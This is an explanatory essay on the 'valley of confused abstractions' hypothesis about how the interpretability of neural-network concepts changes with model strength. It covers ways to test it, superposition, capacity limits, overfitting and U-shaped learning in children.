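# Whether AI systems pass through a stage of confused abstractions before human-level understanding

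## The hypothesis and how it could be measured

The valley of confused abstractions is a conjecture about how the concepts inside AI systems change as the systems get stronger. On this view, very simple models are easy for people to understand, but somewhat stronger models are hard to understand because their concepts only partly fit the things they stand for. Near human ability, the concepts become clean and familiar, and the models become easier to understand again. Well beyond human ability, the concepts stay clean, but people do not have them, so the models become harder to understand. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, drew this as a curve, and Evan Hubinger published it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (November 2019). Hubinger wrote that if the curve is roughly right, looking inside AI systems should stay useful until they reach human-level general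 intelligence, though perhaps not for long afterwards.

### Networks, concepts and tuned models

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The numbers that encode an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, pass through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and passes them to the next. The parameters start out random. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody writes rules for telling a cat from a dog. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares the trained parameters to a compiled computer program for which no source code ever existed, and describes his field's aim as recovering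 something like the source code.

Olah looks for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Sometimes a single neuron, one unit of a layer, responds to the property. Often the feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted mixture of many neurons. Features build on one another. For example, Olah describes a car detector in an image model that responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

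Researchers disagree, however, about what "feature" means. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that they use the word both for a part of the network and for the thing in the input that the part responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reserves it for representations that correspond to a concept people can interpret. Olah does not want the definition to depend on humans, though he concedes that he has no compelling definition of his own. The choice of definition matters for the valley because researchers who count only human-interpretable representations as features will find clear human concepts wherever they find anything, and whatever is confused or unfamiliar will be left as unexplained residue.

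A concept, or abstraction, is a summary that a mind or model uses to treat many different cases alike and to predict things about them. An astronomer can treat a planet as a single heavy point, ignoring its oceans and mountains, and still predict its orbit and its pull on distant bodies. (The example comes from *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 forum post by one of Hubinger's mentees.) A concept is crisp when it tracks one thing cleanly, so that it can be stated briefly and holds across cases. It is confused when it only partly tracks the thing it stands for, typically because it mixes rough rules that conflict or fail in some cases. A concept is alien when it is crisp and useful but people do not have it.

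Much of the recent argument concerns language models, where the kind of training matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents* that such a model treats an instruction as more text to continue. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about an executive order, an internet gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties.

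Instruction tuning continues the same next-word training on examples of requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People compare several answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A tuned model is one that has had instruction tuning, RLHF or both. Today's chatbots are tuned models, often with a further round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Tuning changes how a model answers questions about a concept and may also change the model's underlying concept, so a finding about a base model may not hold for the tuned one.

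### The curve

The horizontal axis of Olah's drawing is "model strength". The vertical axis is interpretability, how easily people can understand what a model computes internally.

Models like linear regression are at the far left. Linear regression predicts a quantity by multiplying each input by a fixed weight and adding the results. If a linear model of house prices gives floor area a weight of 2,000 per square metre, anyone can see that each extra square metre adds 2,000 to the predicted price.

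Interpretability then falls. Hubinger reports that the reason is capacity, roughly how complicated a function a model can represent. Models of middling strength lack the capacity for the full concepts they need, so they rely on "confused concepts that don't quite track the real ...". Such a model presumably still does its job better than a linear one, using many rough rules where the linear model had a single weight, but those rules make it hard for people to understand.

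The curve rises further to the right, because a model with enough capacity can learn the real concept, which is simpler than the collection of rules it replaces. Olah was thinking of image classifiers, having found the stronger InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected the rise to continue until around human-level performance.

Past that point, models move towards concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien. A commenter asked Olah where on the curve he would put AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Olah said he could only speculate without examining it, but guessed that it must have abstractions that human players lack. He expected the abstractions on this downward slope to be extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them, but to take more and more effort to understand. Hubinger suspects that this last fall results from relying on an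 unaided human to interpret the model. With an "amplified overseer", roughly a person whose abilities other AI systems extend, the curve might keep rising or level off.

The drawing therefore shows low interpretability in two places. It is low in the valley because the concepts are bad, and at the far right because the concepts are good but the reader cannot follow them. Measuring interpretability alone gives the same low score in both cases.

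When Hubinger's essay came out, Olah called it a "pretty accurate description" of his views. In December 2022, a forum post titled *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* asked whether the curve held for language models. Olah replied that he had made it for a talk in about 2017, as "a vague intuition", and that people should not take it too seriously. He still thought that some models get harder to understand and then easier, based on observations he described as neither rigorous nor systematic, and he listed several possible causes besides limited capacity. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the valley exists in language models. Because the curve is only a sketch, anyone who wants to test the idea has to decide what to put on each axis.

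### Four properties of a concept

Discussions of the curve tend to run together four properties that a concept in a model can have.

Olah's graph plots interpretability. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests measuring it by showing a person new inputs, asking them to predict the value that the model's concept takes on each, and scoring the predictions against what the model computes. A person who fully understands the model's concept therefore gets full marks even if the concept is mistaken.

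Another property is resemblance to the human concept. Researchers often measure it as representational alignment, which is how closely a model's pattern of similarities between things matches people's. If people judge a trout to be more like a shark than like a dolphin, an aligned model's representation of a trout should be closer to its representation of a shark than to that of a dolphin. Using the same word for a model's concept and a human one is poor evidence that the two resemble each other. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, and argues that a machine's concept of "sentiment" probably differs from a person's in ways that another person's would not. It adds that researchers are biased towards seeing human-like concepts in networks, which is a reason to distrust a quick match.

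Coherence is how consistently a model uses a concept across tasks such as defining it, recognising it and producing examples. It can be tested without comparing the model with people. Accuracy is whether the concept picks out a real pattern in the world and supports true predictions about new cases.

Each of these can fail while the other three hold. Four imaginary models, each with a concept of fish, illustrate this. The human comparison group is ordinary adults who count salmon, sharks, eels and seahorses as fish, but not whales, prawns or cows.

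| Imaginary model | What it does with "fish" | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tangled model | Sorts every animal correctly, as people do, through thousands of small interacting weights | Interpretability |
| Lineage model | Counts every descendant of the earliest fish, so that a cow is a fish | Resemblance to the human concept |
| Two-list model | Defines fish as gilled animals with a backbone and fins, then lists prawns and mussels as examples | Coherence |
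| Whale model | Counts every finned animal that lives in water, and so predicts that whales have gills | Accuracy |

The tangled model illustrates Daniel Filan's objection, in a later review of Hubinger's essay, that a system may use easy concepts that are hard to recover from its internals. Human concepts are easy for humans, yet neuroscientists still struggle to read them off the wiring of a brain. The tangled model also shows how the prediction test can mislead. People could predict how the model would classify new animals because they would classify them the same way. To detect the tangling, a researcher has to run the test on the model's internal units, where people would do badly.

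The lineage model applies a simple rule consistently. The rule matches ancestry, since a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, but people at an aquarium don't sort animals that way. A person can learn the rule in a minute, so a concept may be quite unlike the everyday one and still be interpretable.

The two-list model is the least clear-cut of these cases, because a strict examiner would simply mark the prawns as an error. The model takes its definition from zoology and its examples from what a fishmonger sells. People know both groupings, and each is accurate for its own purpose, but the model treats them as one concept. In real models, incoherence and inaccuracy will often occur together.

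The whale model has to be compared with a different group, such as a community without zoologists, whose members might also believe that whales are fish with gills. The model's concept would then match theirs, be consistent and follow an obvious rule, but still be wrong. Resemblance always depends on which people the model is compared with, and where those people are mistaken, a closer match means a less accurate concept.

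A confused concept of fish, in Olah's sense, would be messier than any of these. An image model with such a concept might output "fish" if the background is blue, if there are scales, or if the outline tapers at both ends, unless it finds fur. It would get most photographs right, but it would call a snake in a pond a fish and miss a seahorse in a glass jar. Its accuracy would be uneven, its rules would contradict one another on unusual cases, it would make errors that people would not, and nobody could predict its output without a long list of exceptions. This concept does badly on all four properties at once, which is probably why they are easy to treat as one.

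### Three horizontal axes

"Model strength" is just as ambiguous. It could mean size, time in training or capability.

Size, measured as the number of parameters, fits the capacity explanation most directly, because a larger network can represent more complicated functions. A clean experiment would be to train models that differ only in size, using the same data and method, and look for the valley as size increases.

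A study across training time follows one model from random parameters to finished ones. The model's size never changes, so a shortage of parameters cannot on its own explain a valley, where concepts are confused halfway through training but crisp by the end. The spacing of measurements also matters more than in a comparison across model sizes. In a separate forum comment, Olah observed that even the supposedly abrupt changes with model size tend to spread over order-of-magnitude changes in training computation, whereas changes during training can be quite fast. His example was the induction head, a component of language models that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Olah says in his 2023 talk that induction heads leave a visible bump in the curve that tracks a model's error during training. A research team that saves only a handful of copies of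 the model could miss a valley that narrow.

Capability is how well a model does its tasks. It is the only one of the three axes with an obvious place for "human level", so it is the natural reading of Olah's label. But capability is not a single scale. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article about that year's international expert assessment, describes general-purpose models that excel in complex contexts and fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. The person who asked the 2022 forum question similarly could not decide where on the curve to put OpenAI's GPT-3, which was already superhuman in some respects. The sensible response is to place a model on the axis one domain at a time, because the same model could have crisp concepts of grammar and confused ones of physical space.

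A model's capability can also change while its size stays the same. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised a small language model, OLMoE Instruct, from an average of 35 to 48 on popular benchmarks by updating only the training that follows the main text-prediction stage. If the valley depends on size, the two versions should have roughly equally confused concepts, and if it depends on capability, the higher-scoring version should have clearer ones. But Lambert thinks lighter recipes like this mostly draw out abilities that the base model already had. The scores could therefore rise by 13 points without the concepts changing, in which case a benchmark average would be a poor measure of the strength that Olah had in mind.

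### Predicted shapes and refuting results

Olah's drawing shows interpretability alone. The reasons behind it imply a course for the other three properties as well, and the courses are different.

| Property | Expected course from weak models to strong ones | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | High, then low, high again near human level, then falling | A fall that continues through human level, or no fall before it |
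| Resemblance to human concepts | Highest near human level, lower on both sides | A peak well below human level, or no decline far beyond it |
| Coherence | High for one crude rule, lower in the valley, then high and staying high | No dip between the simplest models and those near human level |
| Accuracy | Rising throughout | Concepts that become less accurate as capability grows |

The capacity explanation does not require a dip in accuracy. Accuracy rises almost by definition when the curve's horizontal axis is capability. The claim that accuracy falls temporarily as model size or training time increases is separate and stronger, so if researchers looked for such a fall and found none, that would not count against Olah's idea.

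Establishing a valley also requires measuring at least three models, one simple, one middling and one near human level. AlexNet and InceptionV1 are only two, enough to show a slope but not a valley. Researchers must also choose whether to score interpretability as a share of what a model does or as a total. People can understand nearly everything that a tiny language model does, but it does very little. Suppose researchers can explain all ten of a tiny model's skills and fifty of a large model's thousand. The share falls from 100% to 5%, while the total rises fivefold. One reply to *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* suggests that Olah's shape might reappear if the vertical axis showed the total amount of capability that people can interpret. Perhaps it would, but the total can rise even when a model's workings are almost entirely opaque, so the share is what matters to anyone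 hoping to catch a dangerous flaw.

The most serious obstacle to refuting the hypothesis is that nobody has said where the valley ends. When Nanda objected that small language models are easier to interpret than large ones, the questioner replied that large models might not be past the valley yet. That could be true, but the same reply could be made after any unfavorable result, at any model size. Researchers could address this by choosing a domain, fixing in advance the score that counts as human performance there, and examining models that score below and above it. If interpretability falls as models approach that score and keeps falling after they pass it, the hypothesis is wrong for that domain. The questioner's reply also gets weaker with every domain in which models overtake people.

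According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners will arrive at the same concepts because the world favours them. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* treats any bump in Olah's curve as evidence that the hypothesis is at least partly true, since a bump would mean that models can gain power as their concepts come closer to human ones. On a very strong form of the hypothesis, the curve would in some cases never tail off, because human concepts would already be the best available, though the post calls this quite unlikely. However, a rise in interpretability is not much evidence of convergence unless measurements also show that the models' concepts are becoming more like human ones. The lineage model, for example, has a very interpretable concept that is not the everyday human one.

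At the right-hand end, the task is to distinguish alien concepts from confused ones, because people find both hard to predict. Coherence and accuracy help, since an alien concept should score well on both. Olah's remark about effort suggests a further test, and *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* describes a procedure that could be used for it. In its example, a model teaches a person a superhuman chess concept by giving examples and setting quizzes to find the gaps in their understanding. The experimenter then checks how well the person predicts the concept on new board positions. If the concept is alien, there is something definite to learn, and the person's predictions should improve with study until they hold up on positions unlike the ones in the lessons. If it is confused, the person will keep finding new exceptions with each new kind of position.

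## Why a model with too little capacity would form confused concepts

In his reply to *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah describes a trend he had noticed in how easy image models are to understand. A network that recognises handwritten digits with no hidden layer, so that each answer is just a weighted sum of pixels, is easy to understand. Adding a single hidden layer makes it very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the image, are perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet and InceptionV1 are easier still.

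Olah's original explanation was limited capacity. He adds overfitting, superposition, combinations of these, and the possibility that the trend is a quirk of vision models, and he suspects a mix. The dominant cause matters because a confused concept leads to mistakes, while a crisp one that is merely hard to find may not. More capacity would also help with only some of these causes.

### Too little capacity

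"Exactly one of A and B" is about the simplest rule that a weak model cannot represent. For example, a landing light might have one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and be on when exactly one switch is up. A linear model gives each switch a weight, adds the weights of the switches that are up, and predicts "on" if the total exceeds a threshold. With both switches down, the total is zero and the light is off, so the threshold can't be below zero. With one switch up, the light is on, so each weight must exceed the threshold by itself. The two weights together then exceed it too, so the model wrongly predicts "on" when both switches are up. Whatever the weights, it gets at most three of the four cases right.

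The model can get more observations right if it also has the time of day as an input. Suppose that the four positions are equally common over 100 observations, that both switches are up mostly at night (20 times out of 25), and that a single switch is rarely up at night (5 times out of 50). The rule "on if either switch is up, unless it is night" is still linear, with a large negative weight on "night", and it gets 90 observations right instead of 75. But it is a worse description of how the light works, because the wiring doesn't depend on the time. With more inputs, the model could add patches for weekends or for guests, each correcting some errors and introducing others. These patches stop working if the household changes its habits.

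One extra unit makes all of this unnecessary. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If A and B are 1 for up and 0 for down, then ReLU(A + B − 1) is 1 when both switches are up and 0 otherwise, so

A + B − 2 × ReLU(A + B − 1)

is 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 in the other cases. The stronger model's rule is shorter than the weaker model's and has no exceptions. On this explanation the concept itself is confused, and more capacity should cure it, provided that training finds the better rule. It might not, if the patches already score almost perfectly on the training data.

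A model's capacity depends on its number of layers as well as its number of parameters, so a shallow model with many parameters can have room for dozens of patches but not for a simple rule. For example, if a light has ten switches and is on when an odd number of them are up, a model that can only memorise individual settings needs 512 entries, one for every setting that turns the light on. A model with enough layers can instead apply the rule for two switches nine times in a row.

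Rough rules of this kind appear in real models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with almost all of the weights forced to zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to trace. One of the models had to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on how deeply the list is nested. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. An average is a poor substitute for a count because it shrinks as the list gets longer. The researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

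This concept of nesting depth is confused but not hard to understand, since the researchers could state the rule in a sentence and foresee where it would fail. So for limited capacity to explain Olah's valley, a model would have to apply many rough rules at once to the same decision.

### Superposition

Superposition is a different reason why a network might be hard to read. The concepts could be clear, but the network stores more of them than a layer has dimensions, so their representations overlap.

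Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a network small enough to draw. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for the strength of each feature, and most of them are zero. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is an arrow in m-dimensional space that represents one feature. The vector h is the sum of the arrows for the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. To rebuild a feature, the network measures how far h extends along that feature's arrow, adds a number b (the bias) and applies a ReLU. Training changes W and b to bring x′ as close as possible to x.

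With five features that are rarely present and only two dimensions, the arrows settle into a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If the arrows have length one and only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the reading on each neighbour is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and on each of the two far arrows it is cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' readings but also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. Slightly longer arrows and a larger bias can restore that to 1, but the network still outputs zero for the feature whenever its strength is below 0.31.

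The scheme breaks down when certain features occur together. Here are the readings with arrows of length one and a bias of −0.31:

| Feature | Raw reading, only 1 present | Output | Raw reading, 1 and 3 present | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are both present, the output contains neither of them. It contains feature 2, which is absent.

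Such an error matters little if it almost never happens. If each of the five features is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 8% of inputs. At 1%, they coincide in about one input in 1,000. Elhage and colleagues found that how the network stores features depends on how often they are present. When all five are always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. When each is present 20% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 10%, it stores all five in the pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile, because nothing filters out the interference.

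*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as dividing a limited capacity among features. Each feature gets between zero and one dimension, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, each feature gets two fifths of a dimension. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and can fit many more features per dimension with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

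Superposition also explains why a single neuron may respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A neuron measures position along one axis of the space. If arrow 1 of the pentagon lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal neuron responds at full strength to feature 1 and at 0.31 of that strength to features 2 and 5, even if the three features are unrelated. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

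Neurons like these don't prove that a network uses superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a network with enough room for every feature can still have mixed neurons if the features' directions are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls superposition a hypothesis for large language models. Some neurons that look mixed may not be. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined language-model neurons using words with several meanings. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that made a neuron look polysemantic, the two inputs shared a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" beside a river and "bank" on a high street may be responding to the word itself.

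If superposition is the cause, most of the difficulty is in interpreting the network. The network has two distinct features, but a researcher who looks at one neuron sees a blend of them. On the rare inputs where the wrong features are active together, though, the network itself treats one thing as another.

### Whether larger models have less superposition

Scale helps only if the model reaches a point where there are no more useful features to add. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, when features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network stores, so the layer stays as crowded as before.

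*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) examines what happens once a network has room for every feature. It uses the same toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 are present at a time. A narrow network stores some features and ignores the rest completely. As the network gets wider, it stores more features per dimension, so crowding increases until the network is about wide enough to store every feature. Beyond that width, doubling the width halves the crowding. The width at which this turning point occurs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present at once, multiplied by a logarithm. This rise and fall in crowding would make interpretability fall and then recover without any confused concepts. When some features are much more common than others, as in language, the turning point comes at a greater width.

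Real language models still seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature, so the models had to fit more than 50,000 features into at most a few thousand dimensions. All the models were in superposition. The average squared overlap between two tokens' directions fell roughly in proportion to one over the width, so the typical overlap would be about 0.03 at a width of 1,000 and 0.016 at 4,000. Larger models therefore have weaker interference, but many features still share dimensions. Shi and colleagues caution that these measurements come from the final layer, which turns activations into words, and don't establish what happens in the rest of the network.

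*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports that some neurons became more selective as models grew, while others stayed mixed. Those that became more selective were "Rosetta neurons", whose activity closely matches that of a neuron in a separately trained model. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion, the number of Rosetta neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60%. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, one Rosetta neuron scored 0.98 out of 1 at picking out JavaScript from code in several languages. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript, but had no counterpart in a separately trained model, scored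 0.09, compared with 0.06 for random selection.

This split might explain why other results conflict. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) sampled 1,000 random neurons from models of each size and found that neurons in larger models were less tied to a single feature. We would expect this from Dravid and colleagues' result, because a random sample consists mostly of the mixed majority. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reviews research on both sides and describes it as unsettled whether single-feature neurons make a model better or worse. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by rough proxies, such as asking GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron had one thing in common, so I trust the direction of their result more than its size.

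Extra width does help when the number of connections stays fixed. Gao and colleagues made their sparse models larger without adding nonzero weights, and the larger models were both more capable and easier to interpret. Ordinary training doesn't limit the number of nonzero weights. The researchers also found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Overfitting and the variety of the data

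A model overfits when it matches its training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. Olah's reply mentions a paper in which overfitting seemed to make features less interpretable. The paper is very probably *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which Olah co-wrote. The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so they could vary how many different levels the network trained on. Two of the researchers judged whether the network's features consistently picked out the same objects and whether the network used them sensibly. The figures below are averaged over two training runs, and those for the features are also averaged over both judges.

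| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The small, valley-like dip at the top of the last column comes from a single generous rating of 52.5% at 100 levels. The other three ratings there average 9%.

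The paper's diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features appear at a given level of abstraction when, and more or less only when, the training data vary enough at that level. The game CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the researchers found clear features mainly in the layer that locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to rely on memorised arrangements of colour, since the game has only a handful of visual patterns. Later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

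*Understanding RL Vision* calls the hypothesis "highly unproven". The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. When the researchers added variety to the game's graphics, one of their methods for visualising features still produced nothing useful. They suspect variety helps only if the task requires the network to deal with it.

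Here the concept itself is confused, at least in the networks that trained on few levels. With 100 levels, the network seems to have memorised how long each level lasts, using irrelevant background objects as cues. Limited capacity can't be the reason, because the same kind of network learned much better features from more levels. A larger network trained on the same 100 levels would have no more need to learn what a buzzsaw is, and could memorise more. More varied data should fix the confusion. Developers tend to increase data and model size together, so interpretability could rise with model strength because of the extra data but appear to be a benefit of capacity.

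### When the causes combine

Memorised examples are especially easy to put in superposition. Each input is a single training example, so two memorised examples never occur together and can't interfere with each other. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, tested this by training the toy model on limited datasets. The model had two dimensions in which to represent 10,000 features, each present 0.1% of the time. With few examples, the features' arrows form a meaningless scatter, but the examples sit at the corners of a polygon. The network has stored the examples and learned nothing general about the features. With a large dataset, it stores five of the features in a pentagon and mostly ignores the others. At intermediate dataset sizes, neither the examples nor the features form a clean pattern, and error on new data temporarily rises.

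Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found that the switch to real features came once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data. He also repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, and the network stored it alongside four real features, in the place where the fifth would have gone. A researcher who expected five features of the same kind would be baffled by the result, and extra capacity would not turn the memorised example into a general concept.

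Olah suggests that limited capacity could increase superposition in a similar way. A model that can't represent the true rule uses odd heuristics instead, and these may rely more on superposition. This is plausible in the landing light example, because a patch for "both switches up on a weekend afternoon" is rarely relevant, so storing it on top of other features does little harm. The model would then have a confused concept that is also hard to read, and separating the overlapping features would reveal only a list of patches.

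The toy model leaves out part of the capacity problem, because its network is given the features and only has to store them. Computing a new feature takes more capacity. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit about features of the form "A and B", which is what the extra unit computes for the landing light. If only a few features are present at once, the width needed to store them grows with the logarithm of their number. The width needed to compute them grows at least as fast as the square root of their number, for a network of fixed depth and precision that must be adaptable to any assignment of pairs to outputs. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would take a width of about 20 to store and at least 1,000 to compute. The bound doesn't cover a network built for one particular set of pairs, but it suggests that a network could have the capacity to store a concept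 without having the capacity to compute it.

Too little room for computation doesn't necessarily produce confused concepts, either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute a simple function of each of 100 features. When training minimised the squared error, the network computed the function for half the features and ignored the rest. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, the network computed the function imperfectly for all 100, using each neuron for 10 to 12 features. Olah's explanation assumes something like the second result, and whether real training produces it may depend on what the training penalises.

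### Peculiarities of vision

Every model in Olah's sequence works on images, and he allows that the trend may be specific to vision, or even to the models he studied. One commenter on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* had found that a tiny network for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) was very clean, and guessed that the type of input explains the difference. Words and digits are already separate symbols, which suit tidy algorithms. An image model must first turn raw pixels into something meaningful, and a small one may use up most of its parameters doing so. This would fit Nanda's observation that tiny language models are fairly easy to interpret. If the guess is right, the confusion in small image models is real and scale should reduce it, but there is little reason to expect the same valley in text models.

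Olah thinks superposition is the main reason language models are hard to interpret, because their features tend to be much sparser than those of vision models. If he is right, language models of every size so far could be hard to interpret without any of them having confused concepts.

His image sequence can't separate the causes, because the training data change along with the models. The early networks learned from handwritten digits or small pictures, while AlexNet and InceptionV1 learned from the far more varied photographs in ImageNet. The diversity hypothesis predicts that this change in data would bring an improvement even if capacity made no difference. Comparing AlexNet with InceptionV1 is more informative, since both used ImageNet. But InceptionV1 has only about a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet, arranged in 22 layers instead of eight. If capacity explains why InceptionV1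 is easier to interpret, then capacity must mean the ability to build concepts up in stages, as with the ten switches, and a graph with parameter count on the horizontal axis would put the two models in the wrong order.

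## Whether learners get worse before they get better

Even a learner with plenty of capacity may be confused for a while as it moves from a simple idea to the right one. Psychologists call a drop in performance followed by a recovery U-shaped learning, and the classic examples come from children.

### Children

Many English-speaking children say "went" correctly at first, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". Most English verbs form the past tense by adding -ed, but about 180 have their own forms, as Marcus (1996) explains in *Why do children say "breaked"?* Parents almost never say "goed", so children can't simply be imitating them. The usual explanation is that children first memorise "went" as a separate word, then discover the -ed rule and apply it too widely, so they get this verb wrong more often than before even though they know more about English.

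Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in language acquisition*, analysed 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances by 83 children. They found that errors such as "goed" are rare, and argued that a child who says "goed" after learning "went" still knows that "went" is correct and has made a slip of speech. If they are right, only the child's speech gets worse. Critics reply that most children's overall error rate would be low even if they accepted both forms for a time, and that three children whose speech researchers had followed for years did go through substantial periods of such errors. Counting errors doesn't settle whether the child's knowledge also gets worse.

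Children's ideas about the shape of the Earth are closer to what Olah means by a confused concept. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, questioned first-, third- and fifth-graders (roughly ages 6 to 11). Many said that the Earth is round but also that it has an edge from which people could fall. Vosniadou and Brewer argued that most of this apparent inconsistency disappears if the children were consistently picturing something other than a sphere. They identified five such pictures: a rectangle, a disc, a flattened sphere, a hollow sphere with people living inside, and a "dual Earth", with a round Earth in the sky and a flat one underfoot.

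Nobes, Frede and Panagiotaki (2022) describe the sequence this theory proposes. A child first believes that the Earth is flat, based on everyday observation. Adults then say that it is a sphere, and the child builds a "synthetic" model to reconcile the two ideas before finally acquiring the scientific one. The child's accuracy needn't fall at any point, because the flat Earth was already wrong, but the child becomes harder for an adult to understand. An adult can easily recognize "it's flat" as a mistake, but "it's round and you can fall off" makes no sense until the adult works out that the child has two Earths in mind.

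The synthetic models may partly result from how the researchers questioned the children. *Mental models of the earth* relied on drawings and open questions, and later experiments found that both methods make naive models look more common. *Is the world round or flat?* gave 59 children aged 6 to 8 and 33 adults multiple-choice questions and a set of three-dimensional models to choose from. Even the youngest children preferred the scientific answers. This suggests that some of them had better concepts than their drawings implied, though it doesn't prove that they fully understood a spherical Earth, because recognising the right answer is easier than producing it.

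### Why broad distinctions come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives exactly how a simple network can start making a false prediction during training and later stop. The network receives the name of an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as flying. It is a deep linear network, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, between them.

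The theory breaks the training data down into patterns. One pattern might separate animals from plants, and another might separate birds from fish. Each pattern has a strength s, which is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the data. (In mathematical terms, the strengths are the singular values of the matrix linking items to properties.) If a(t) is how much of a pattern the network has learned by time t, then

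a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the small amount present at the start, and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at s. This happens because the weights of the two layers are multiplied together. While both are close to zero, changing one has little effect on the output, so learning is slow. As they grow, changing either one has more effect, so learning speeds up. The time needed to learn a pattern almost completely is roughly proportional to 1/s, so strong patterns are learned first.

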